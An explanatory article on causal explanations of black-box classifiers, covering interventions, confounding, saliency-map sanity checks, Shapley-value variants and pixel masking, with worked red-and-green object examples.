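# Causal explanations of black-box classifiers: generative explainers and the role of interventions

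## What does it mean to explain a classifier causally?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs, or loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Classifiers built by machine learning apply rules that nobody wrote down. A training procedure adjusts the program's parameters, often many millions of them, until its outputs match labelled examples. The resulting classifier may be accurate even if people can't read its rules. A causal explanation of a classifier identifies the properties of an input that change the output when someone alters them and keeps everything else the same. A property that only correlates with an output in the data does not count as a cause, even if the correlation is strong.

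Explaining a classifier causally combines explainable AI with the mathematical theory of causation. Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people usable accounts of what trained models do. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators have developed the theory of causation since the 1990s, and many epidemiologists and social scientists now use it. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) joined the two by defining an aspect of the data as explaining the output to the extent that changing only that aspect changes the output.

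### Black boxes, and explanation after training

A trained classifier f takes an input x, such as the grid of numbers that makes up an image, and returns either a single number or one probability for each class. Treating f as a black box means explaining it only by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs, even if its internal workings are known. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) applies its causal definitions both to classifiers that are black boxes and to those that one merely chooses to treat that way. Some methods need slightly more than the outputs. The method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also needs the gradient, the rate at which each class probability changes with each input value. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) uses only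 the outputs.

These explanations are post hoc, meaning they come after training, when the parameters no longer change. A local explanation accounts for the output on one input, such as one applicant's refusal, while a global explanation accounts for the classifier's behaviour over a class, such as everything it labels "bicycle". A global explanation is not enough to explain a single output because, as Penzel and Denzler point out, a property that matters on average can be hidden in a particular image or overshadowed by something else in it. For example, fur colour might influence a cat-and-dog classifier in general but have little effect on its output for a picture where the animal stands behind a sofa.

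### Red and green objects

Suppose a classifier receives pictures of individual objects, half of them red and half green. In total, 90% of the red objects and 10% of the green ones are round, and the rest are square. The classifier outputs 1 if the object is round and 0 if it is square, and it does not use colour. A typical hundred objects will include 45 red round ones, 5 red square, 5 green round and 45 green square.

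The classifier outputs 1 for 90% of the red objects and 10% of the green ones, a difference of 0.8. Switching the colour in each picture and running the classifier again does not change the output, so the difference under intervention is 0. The first figure accurately describes the recorded outputs, but anyone who used it to explain the classifier would wrongly conclude that colour drives the output.

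Real networks can behave like this. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Colour therefore predicted the right answer well, but with enough training data the network gave the same prediction for two images that differed only in the colour of the bar.

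### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Ordinary probability notation can describe the outputs logged when the colour was red, P(output | colour = red), but it cannot express the act of switching the colour. Pearl's theory adds a notation for this by starting from the mechanism that generates the data. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) formally defines an SCM as having four parts: background variables U, determined by factors outside the model; variables V, determined by the model; one function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U.

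The first example is a game with two dice. The dice are the background variables, and the players see only the sum X and the difference Y. The difference is 0 with probability 1/6. A player who learns that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show a one, so the difference must be 0.

An intervention, written do(X = 2), replaces the equation for X with X = 2 and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the dice game, this means overwriting the sum on the scoreboard with a 2. The equation for the difference, Y, does not contain the sum, so the chance that Y = 0 stays at 1/6, whereas observing a sum of 2 would change that chance.

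The red and green objects need a story about why colour and shape go together. Suppose that two workshops make them:

- workshop = first or second, with equal chance
- colour = red if the workshop is the first, green if it is the second
- shape = round with probability 0.9 in the first workshop and 0.1 in the second, otherwise square
- image = a picture of an object of that colour and shape, with chance details of lighting and position
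- output = 1 if the image shows a round object, otherwise 0

The intervention do(colour = red) replaces the second line with "colour = red" for every object. The images change, since colour appears in the fourth line. Shapes do not, since painting an object does not reshape it. Half of all the objects are still round, so the average output is 0.5. The intervention do(colour = green) gives 0.5 as well. In symbols, with E for the average:

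E[f | colour = red] − E[f | colour = green] = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

E[f | do(colour = red)] − E[f | do(colour = green)] = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

The second line is an instance of what Goyal and colleagues named the causal concept effect.

### Confounding and adjustment

The gap between 0.8 and 0 is confounding, an association between two variables that comes from a common cause rather than from one affecting the other. Here the common cause is the workshop, which determines the colour and changes the probability of each shape, and the shape determines the output.

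The problem is most harmful in medicine. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) describes a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if both kinds of treatment work equally well, the expensive ones will be associated with worse outcomes in the records.

The surest remedy is to take the choice away from the common cause: toss a coin for each object and paint it accordingly. Where nobody can do that, it is sometimes possible to compute the answer from the log, provided the log records enough. The usual tool is backdoor adjustment. To find the effect of X on Y, one looks for a set of recorded variables Z that satisfies two conditions, which *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) quotes from Pearl's textbook. No variable in Z may be a consequence of X, and Z must block every path between X and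 Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Such paths are the "back doors" through which a common cause creates an association. If Z qualifies, then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the values z of Z.

In the example, the back-door path runs from colour back to the workshop, then forward through shape and the image to the output. Adjusting for shape blocks this path. The classifier outputs 1 for every round red object and 0 for every square one, and half of all objects are round, so the formula gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5 for red. The sum is the same for green, so the difference is correctly 0. The log gives 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9 for red. The only difference between the two calculations for red is that the log weights the two shapes by how common they are among red objects, while the formula weights them by how common they are among all objects.

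Adjusting for the workshop, the actual common cause, would fail here because every object from the first workshop is red. The log contains no green objects from that workshop to compare with them.

Adjustment depends on having the right causal diagram. The diagram is easy to write down for drawings of two shapes in two colours, but Goyal and colleagues think this is mostly hopeless for photographs, because nobody can list all the confounders between, say, the presence of a car and the rest of a street scene. They conclude that one should try to intervene on the image itself, or at least approximate the intervention, and most methods for explaining image classifiers causally do this.

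### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts causal questions into three levels, which he has also pictured as the rungs of a ladder. The lowest level is association, written P(y | x), and its activity is seeing. For the classifier, a question at this level might be how much more often it outputs 1 for red objects than for green ones. We can compute the answer, 0.8, from the log. According to *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), traditional interpretability methods mainly worked at this level.

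The second rung is intervention, or doing, written P(y | do(x)). For example, if someone painted every red object green and every green object red, the average output would not change.

The third rung holds counterfactuals, which concern a single past case. For example, if the classifier output 1 for a red, round object, would it still have output 1 had the object been green? Kaddour and colleagues set out Pearl's three-step procedure for answering such questions. Abduction infers the background circumstances of the case from the observations, here the shape, the lighting and the position. Action changes the equation for colour, setting it to green. Prediction runs the altered model with the inferred circumstances. The object is still round, so the output would still have been 1.

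The average output under do(colour = green) was 0.5, and the counterfactual output for this object is 1. These are consistent because the intervention averages over the whole population, half of which is square, while the counterfactual keeps what we know about this object. Kaddour and colleagues give an equivalent example from image editing. A generator used to produce pictures of a certain object against a new background may return a very varied set. But to show what one particular picture would have looked like with another background, it should change only the background.

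An answer on one rung does not generally yield an answer on the next. A second classifier might ignore shape and output 1 at random for 90% of red objects and 10% of green ones. Its log of colours and outputs would look the same as the first classifier's, but switching the colour would now change the average output by 0.8. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, find the same problem in research on large language models, where researchers often describe associations between a model's internal activity and its behaviour in words that only an intervention or a counterfactual could justify.

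*The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) warns that the word "counterfactual" has quite distinct meanings in explainable AI and in Pearl's work. In explainable AI, a "counterfactual explanation" is any altered input that gets a different output. A red square would be one for the red round object, since its output is 0. A counterfactual in Pearl's sense describes what would have happened under a stated change, and the output may stay the same.

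### The world, the classifier and the outcome

Much confusion about causal explanation comes from failing to distinguish three systems. The first is the world that produces the inputs, including the workshops, the paint and the camera. The second is the classifier, which maps an input to an output. The third is the real outcome that someone wants the classifier to predict.

The causes of a classifier's output can be entirely different from the causes of the outcome it predicts. Suppose the owner of the workshops uses the classifier to predict which objects will crack, and that red paint is the only cause of cracking. Every red object cracks and no green one does. The classifier outputs 1 for round objects, so it is right about the 45 red round objects and the 45 green square ones in every hundred, an accuracy of 90%. Its output depends only on shape, even though colour causes the cracking.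 "Shape" is therefore the correct causal explanation of this classifier, but changing the objects' shape would not reduce cracking.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the separation explicit by using one set of symbols for the true features of an object and another for the values given to the algorithm. The two normally agree, but an experimenter can enter "green" for a red object without changing the object. The only causal knowledge this experiment needs is that a program's inputs cause its output. Its result does not depend on whether colour causes shape in the workshops or the reverse.

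Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, appear to disagree, but the dispute is largely about whether "cause" refers to the model or the world. They study the same operation, changing one feature in the model while holding the others fixed, and call its result "inherently association". Their example is a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure increases the predicted drownings, so within the model the figure causes the prediction. Cheng and colleagues reserve the word "cause" for the world, where ice cream sales do not cause drownings.

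They also prove that a feature has a non-zero average effect in the model exactly when it is a direct cause of the outcome in the world, provided that four conditions hold: the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly, the data reflect the causal diagram faithfully, no relevant variable is missing, and no feature is a consequence of the outcome. These conditions are demanding, and the ice cream model fails at least one of them because it leaves out hot weather.

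The purpose of an explanation determines which system to explain. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast a bank with a cancer laboratory. An applicant refused by the bank wants to know what would change the decision of the bank's model, so the explanation must be true to the model. A biologist who trains a model on gene activity cares much less about the model than about which genes affect the response to a drug. From here on, a causal explanation of a classifier means one that answers the applicant's kind of question.

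The applicant's question is much easier to study than most causal questions because the classifier runs on a computer and does not change between runs. An experimenter can run the same image through it a thousand times with a thousand small changes, and no run affects the next. This is seldom possible outside a computer. As Pearl observes, one cannot take people who received a drug and run the experiment again to see how they would have fared without it. Nor can anyone make a patient ten years younger, or photograph a street again at the same instant without the cars.

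Penzel and Denzler draw a causal diagram in which the labels influence the training data, the training data determine the classifier's parameters, and the parameters together with a new input produce the output. An experiment on the finished classifier holds the parameters fixed, so it can establish that the output depends on fur colour, but not what in the training data caused that dependence.

The other limit affects nearly every method for images. The classifier takes pixels as input, but the interesting questions concern properties such as colour, age or the presence of a car. Turning "the same scene without the car" into a grid of pixels requires knowledge of how scenes produce images, which belongs to the first system. In their diagram, Goyal and colleagues draw a thick arrow from the image to the output, representing a mechanism that can be inspected directly, and thin arrows from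 the concepts to the image, representing a natural process that people understand only in part.

### Variational autoencoders and mutual information

One way to approximate that natural process is with a generative model, a program trained to produce new inputs that resemble those in a data set. The variational autoencoder (VAE), a common kind in early work on causal explanation, consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an image x and returns a probability distribution q(z | x) over codes, where a code z is a short list of numbers. The decoder takes a code and returns an image. A 64-by-64 image has 4,096 pixels, but its code might have ten coordinates, called latent factors.

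Training pulls the two networks in two directions. The decoder should rebuild each image from its code, which is the reconstruction requirement. The codes, taken together, should also follow a simple distribution p(z) fixed in advance, the prior, usually a bell curve in each coordinate with the coordinates independent of one another. For each image, training tries to make the following quantity large:

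E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the original image given its code. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the prior. Without this penalty, the codes could be scattered with wide gaps between them, and a code from a gap might decode to a blurry image. The penalty lets one draw a new code from the prior, or slightly change one coordinate of an existing code, and expect a plausible image.

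A VAE is useful for explanation because we can nudge one latent coordinate and decode the result. If one coordinate happened to control colour and another shape, moving the first would change an object's colour but not its shape. An experimenter could then pass the decoded pictures to the classifier and watch its output. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate their method with such a pair of coordinates and a classifier that detects colour, so only moving the colour coordinate changes the output.

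It remains to put a number on "changes the output". A difference of averages is one choice. Another is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about a second:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2. The result is 0 when the variables are independent and positive when they depend on each other in any way. In the log of red and green objects, shape and output share 1 bit because shape determines the output. Colour and output share about 0.53 bits, although the classifier does not use colour.

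Mutual information is therefore a measure on the first rung, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, who build their method on it, say that it is in general correlational. The way the data arise can give it a causal reading. If a coin toss decides the colour of each object, colour no longer provides any information about the workshop, and the mutual information falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

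## Why can an explanation credit a feature that the classifier ignores?

Attribution methods give each feature of an input, such as a pixel or a column in a table of loan applicants, a number for its share in one particular output. Some popular attribution methods would give colour part of the credit for the output of the classifier of red and green objects, only because colour and output are correlated in the log. Others produce much the same picture whatever the classifier has learned.

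Like a causal explanation, the simplest saliency map shows the effects of interventions, but these interventions are tiny changes to single pixels.

### Gradients as small interventions

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented an early saliency map for neural networks, which highlights the areas of an image that bear on a chosen class. The value at pixel i is the gradient of the class score f:

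∂f/∂x_i = lim [f(x with x_i + h in place of x_i) − f(x)] / h, as h shrinks to 0

The numerator of this fraction is the result of an experiment in which we run the classifier on the image, brighten one pixel by h while leaving the others alone, and run the classifier again. The experiment sets one input by force, so it belongs on the second rung of Pearl's ladder. In practice, a single backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the pixels.

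Sarpong and Commey (2026) classify all gradient methods as associational in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works. This is fair for questions about the world outside the computer but wrong for questions about the classifier, because the derivative of f at x does not depend on which pixel values tend to occur together in the data.

But the small step is a weakness. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the map would leave this feature blank, even though lowering x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0.

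Treating pixels as the unit causes the opposite error. Suppose a classifier adds up the red and green light from an object, giving both the same positive weight. Every gradient on the object is positive, so the map highlights the whole object. Repainting the object from red to green replaces some red light with the same amount of green, so the output does not change. The map correctly shows that each red and green value affects the output, but anyone who concluded that colour matters would be wrong.

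### Integrated gradients

To get past the flat regions, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. For object recognition the baseline is typically a black image. The credit for feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the function has slope 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and slope 0 over the rest. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the features' credits add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

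If f does not depend on x_i, its derivative with respect to x_i is 0 everywhere, so x_i gets no credit. But the credit of a feature that f uses depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs between baseline and input. For the same reason, a black pixel gets no credit against a black baseline, even if the classifier relies on that pixel being dark.

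### Randomising the classifier

Saliency maps often look convincing because they trace the outline of the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. They intervened by altering the classifier, then checked whether the map changed.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of saliency maps. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the map with the original at each stage. A variant randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. The networks were Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The second test trained the smaller networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can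 only guess on new images, so a map that explains what a network has learned should differ from the map for a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients changed in both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser map that uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. Neither did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps. Both methods produced maps that resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. A map like that will outline a bird whether or not the classifier uses the bird. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later compared eight methods on images and found that all those that leave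 the gradient calculation unmodified respond to random weights.

With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the experimenters had randomised many layers, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed credits fell to about zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the surviving outline to the multiplication by the input, because an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image.

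This result had already been disputed. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had reported high correlations for integrated gradients when their signs were ignored. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced these correlations to the way the comparison was made. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black, so with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives them zero credit whatever the network. Those shared zeros push the correlation towards 1. Leaving out the black pixels lowered it to about 0.4, and keeping the signs lowered it to 0. Sundararajan and Taly concluded only that this experiment had not shown the method to be untrustworthy.

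*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raised a more basic criticism, that the test is confounded. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses, which opens a back-door path from the network to the map. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of the trained network will highlight it, and a map of a random network may well do the same. The similarity is therefore not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image paired an object from a relevant group, such as an espresso, with one from an irrelevant group, such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the relevant object. Guided Backpropagation now passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones. The plain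 gradient also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check may be too weak to distinguish between the methods in use.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the scores can also be high for poor maps. Pure noise scores very well because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Yet randomising only the upper layers should leave part of a good map unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer, trained or random, can make the output depend on it, so the map should stay blank there. Binder and colleagues also replaced parts of images with blurred copies and measured the change in output. Guided Backpropagation predicted the changes better than plain or integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from randomisation.

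These replies narrow what the checks can be used for. A map that stays the same however the classifier's behaviour changes cannot explain that behaviour, but the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods. Researchers still use the checks in roughly this way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, includes a 2024 refinement that averages the comparison over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and reports that, for one method it examined, SplitLRP, the maps from before and after randomising the last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, but their summary table lists integrated gradients as simply passing, which omits the difference between the results for the picture and for the signed numbers.

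### Shapley values and missing features

For tables of data, the usual attribution method comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be what a group S of players would win alone. Bring the players in one at a time, note how much each adds to the winnings on arrival, and average over every possible order. For d players, player i receives

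φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S without i. In an explanation the players are the features, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the features in S are known.

But a classifier cannot run on half an input. A loan model that expects age and income needs a number for income even when the calculation leaves income out. Something has to fill the gap, and there are two main choices, where x_S stands for the known values of the input and X_R for the remaining features:

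- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- marginal, or interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The conditional version averages the classifier's output over the recorded cases that share the known values. The marginal version averages the output over all recorded cases, after overwriting the known features in each case with the values from the input being explained. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

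Janzing and colleagues show how far they can differ, using a classifier that copies its first input, f(x1, x2) = x1. Each input is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and the two are always equal in the data. The example input is x1 = x2 = 1.

| Known features | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Among recorded cases with x2 = 1, x1 is always 1, so the conditional average is 1. Setting x2 to 1 in every case doesn't change x1, so half the outputs are still 0.

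With two features there are two orders of arrival, each with weight 1/2. Under conditional filling:

φ1 = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

φ2 = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

Under marginal filling:

φ1 = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ½

φ2 = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Both pairs add up to 1/2, the gap between this output and the average output. But the conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that does not appear in the formula for f.

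An ignored feature can get credit even when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose the classifier of red and green objects received colour and shape as two columns instead of a picture. For a red, round object, the conditional averages are 0.5 with nothing known, 0.9 with colour known and 1 with shape known. Conditional averaging then gives colour a credit of 0.2 and shape 0.3, while marginal filling gives them 0 and 0.5. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ. If the first feature has weight 0 and the second has weight β, the first still gets a conditional credit of ρβx1/2.

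Crediting x2 is consistent with the Shapley axiom that a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, because the axiom applies to the value function v, not to the classifier f. Under conditional filling, x2 adds something to v because knowing x2 also reveals x1.

### Why intervention leads to the marginal average

The derivation by Janzing and colleagues relies on their separation of an object's true features from the values someone enters into the program. Write X̃ for the true features, X for the entered values and Y for the output. In normal use the causal model has two lines:

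- X_j = X̃_j for every feature j
- Y = f(X_1, …, X_d)

The intervention do(X_S = x_S) replaces the first line with a constant for each feature in S. For the remaining features R that line still holds, so they keep the joint distribution they have in the population, including any correlations among themselves. The second line does not change either. The output is therefore f(x_S, X_R), and its average is

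E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = Σ f(x_S, x_R) P(x_R) = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

where the sum runs over the values of the remaining features. This is the marginal average. The conditional average would use P(x_R | x_S) as its weights, as though typing a new value into one column changed the others. Marginal filling also guarantees that an ignored feature gets no credit: if f does not depend on x_i, overwriting it never changes any of the averages.

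Backdoor adjustment for the remaining features gives the same formula. Unlike the adjustment for the workshop, this one still works when the log has gaps. No recorded case has x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, but anyone can run the classifier on that input.

SHAP, the software package that made Shapley values popular, came with a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee that defined these values using conditional averages. Conditional averages were hard to compute, so the software approximated them with marginal averages. Other researchers then worked on making the approximation closer. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal averages were the right quantity to use, and that replacing them with closer approximations of the conditional averages made the results worse.

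### What conditional values are good for

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe an information-based argument for conditional values and trace it to Adler and colleagues. A feature with no effect of its own may be a proxy for one that does have an effect, and an auditor may want to know this. Their example is redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods as a way of refusing a racial group.

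Suppose x1 records whether an applicant lives in a certain district and x2 whether they belong to a certain ethnic group, and the two always agree. The bank's classifier uses only the district. The interventional credit for ethnic group is 0, which correctly reflects that changing this entry on the form would not alter the decision. The conditional credit is 1/4, which reflects that anyone who knows only the applicant's group can predict the decision perfectly. An auditor who saw only the interventional credit might miss the discrimination.

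However, this auditor could not use conditional values to find out which column the classifier reads. A classifier that copied x2 would give the same outputs on every recorded case, so the two credits would still be 1/4 each. This makes it hard to accept the claim in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) that conditional values are true to the model as well as to the data, at least if "the model" means the function the bank runs. The same paper favors interventional values in court and conditional values in a hospital.

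Conditional values also depend on which features the dataset includes. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding a redundant feature can change the credit of the others even when the model behaves identically on all real data. In the two-feature example, adding a third feature that always equals the other two would cut every conditional credit from 1/4 to 1/6, including the credit of the only feature the model uses. The marginal credits would stay at 1/2 and 0, and the new feature would get 0. Conditional values are also hard to compute, since exact values for d features require 2^d different distributions.

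Rozenfeld calls the conditional approach unsound. For two correlated features, the conditional credits equal the average of two causal calculations, one assuming that the first feature causes the second and the other assuming the reverse. On this view, the method assumes causal links where there is only correlation. The objection holds for anyone who reads the credits as causal effects, but an auditor who wants to know what the data reveal about a decision has not assumed any causal link.

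Critics object to interventional values mainly because they depend on the classifier's output for combinations of features that never occur, such as a child under sixteen with a driving licence. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) replies that this matters little to someone mapping the classifier's decision boundary, and that regulators may even want to see how the classifier handles odd cases. It also distinguishes interventional values from causal Shapley values, in which an intervention on one real-world feature also changes the features it affects. Causal Shapley values require a causal diagram of the world.

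### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree about which version to use, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice "a source of controversy". Sarpong and Commey hold that it depends on the question a person wants to answer. Interventional values describe how the output would change if someone forced a feature to a different value, while conditional values describe how the expected output changes once someone observes the feature. Chen and colleagues had also argued that neither choice is right in general. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional values by default, with a discussion of conditional values where the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. They also ask every study to state which version it computed, since "the Shapley value" of a feature is otherwise undefined.

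The same survey warns against reading any standard attribution as "feature i caused the prediction" without strong assumptions about how the data arose. That warning is too broad for interventional values, since the derivation above needs no causal model of the data. It does apply to the claim that a feature matters for the underlying phenomenon, such as whether borrowers repay. It also applies to the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the output by φ_i, because a Shapley value is an average over many fillings, and even a correct one does not predict the result of any single change.

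## Can one intervene directly on pixels?

A Shapley value for a photograph needs something to put where the left-out pixels were, and so does any other method that explains a classifier by taking part of an image away. The usual answer is masking: cover a region with grey, black, blur or random noise, run the classifier again and record how far the output falls. If m is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and r is the filler, the altered image is

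x_masked = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ r,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The region's credit is f(x) − f(x_masked).

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) examines three well-known ways of intervening on pixels. Sliding Patch moves a grey square, 29 pixels wide, across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. LIME divides the image into about 50 irregular patches, greys out random groups of them and fits a simple linear model to the results. It takes each patch's weight in that model as the patch's importance. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest region that can be blurred to make the classifier stop recognising the class.

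All three set pixels by force, so they are interventions on the classifier's input. The difficulty is in saying what the intervention was.

### Missing content or a strange picture?

In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a classifier recognises a freight car in a photograph with probability 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowers the probability to 0.391. Greying out patches of the background, with the car still in view, lowers it to 0.003. This larger drop probably occurred because the training photographs contained nothing like this scatter of grey shapes, rather than because the background matters more than the car.

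Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found the same effect across ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they blacked out random squares in a picture of a flatworm, a convolutional network called ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", which the mask resembles. Over many images, masking shifted the network's outputs towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It also made the explanations unreliable. LIME maps made with eight different filler colours agreed with one another hardly better than random maps did.

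Medical images have the same problem. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

A mask can also remove too little. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and found that a classifier still named the species correctly in 26.4% of them when the filler was blur and 13.3% when it was grey, perhaps because the outline survived. With random noise the figure fell to 4.4%, but we can't tell how much of that drop came from losing the bird and how much from the strangeness of the noise.

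Kumar and colleagues raise the general form of this objection against interventional Shapley values. Their example is a model trained on three columns, the third of which is always the product of the first two. Fixing the first two and drawing the third from other rows almost always breaks that rule. The training data contains no rows that break it, so the model's outputs on them depend on how it extrapolates, and the Shapley values depend on those outputs. Kumar and colleagues also describe how other researchers exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so that the explanation makes the model look fair.

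The objection undermines the step from the effect of grey patches in this picture to the effect of having no background. That step needs the further assumption that the classifier treats grey as an absence of content. The measurements are still correct, since the classifier does output 0.003 for the picture with the grey patches.

Two methods can make that assumption safer. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, can run without some of them, and Jain and colleagues found that its predictions stayed sensible even with large parts of the image removed. This requires access to the network's workings, whereas a method by Sridhar and colleagues needs only the outputs. They fit a linear correction that makes the answer for a masked image match the answer for the whole image, and it improved LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan classifier. But the corrected program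 is no longer the original classifier, and the fitting rewards it for answering "tumor" even when the mask covers the tumour.

### Removing pixels and training again

Another response is to train the network on masked images, so that they resemble its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps this way in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, and called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They used a map to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced a share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. Accuracy should fall faster with a better map as more pixels are replaced.

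Replacing a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network, since the remaining 10% of the pixels still contained enough information to classify most photographs.

The common saliency methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation) were no better than a random ranking at finding the informative pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, were much better.

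But the retrained network is not the network that produced the maps, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a classifier recognises buses only by their wheels, and a map correctly highlights the wheels. When the wheels are removed, a new network can learn to use the windows instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues reply that testing many levels of removal will reveal such redundancy, because accuracy will drop suddenly once the last informative pixels are removed. That helps to detect redundancy, but it doesn't show which of the redundant features the original classifier used. ROAR measures how much the removed pixels reveal about the label, which is a property of the data.

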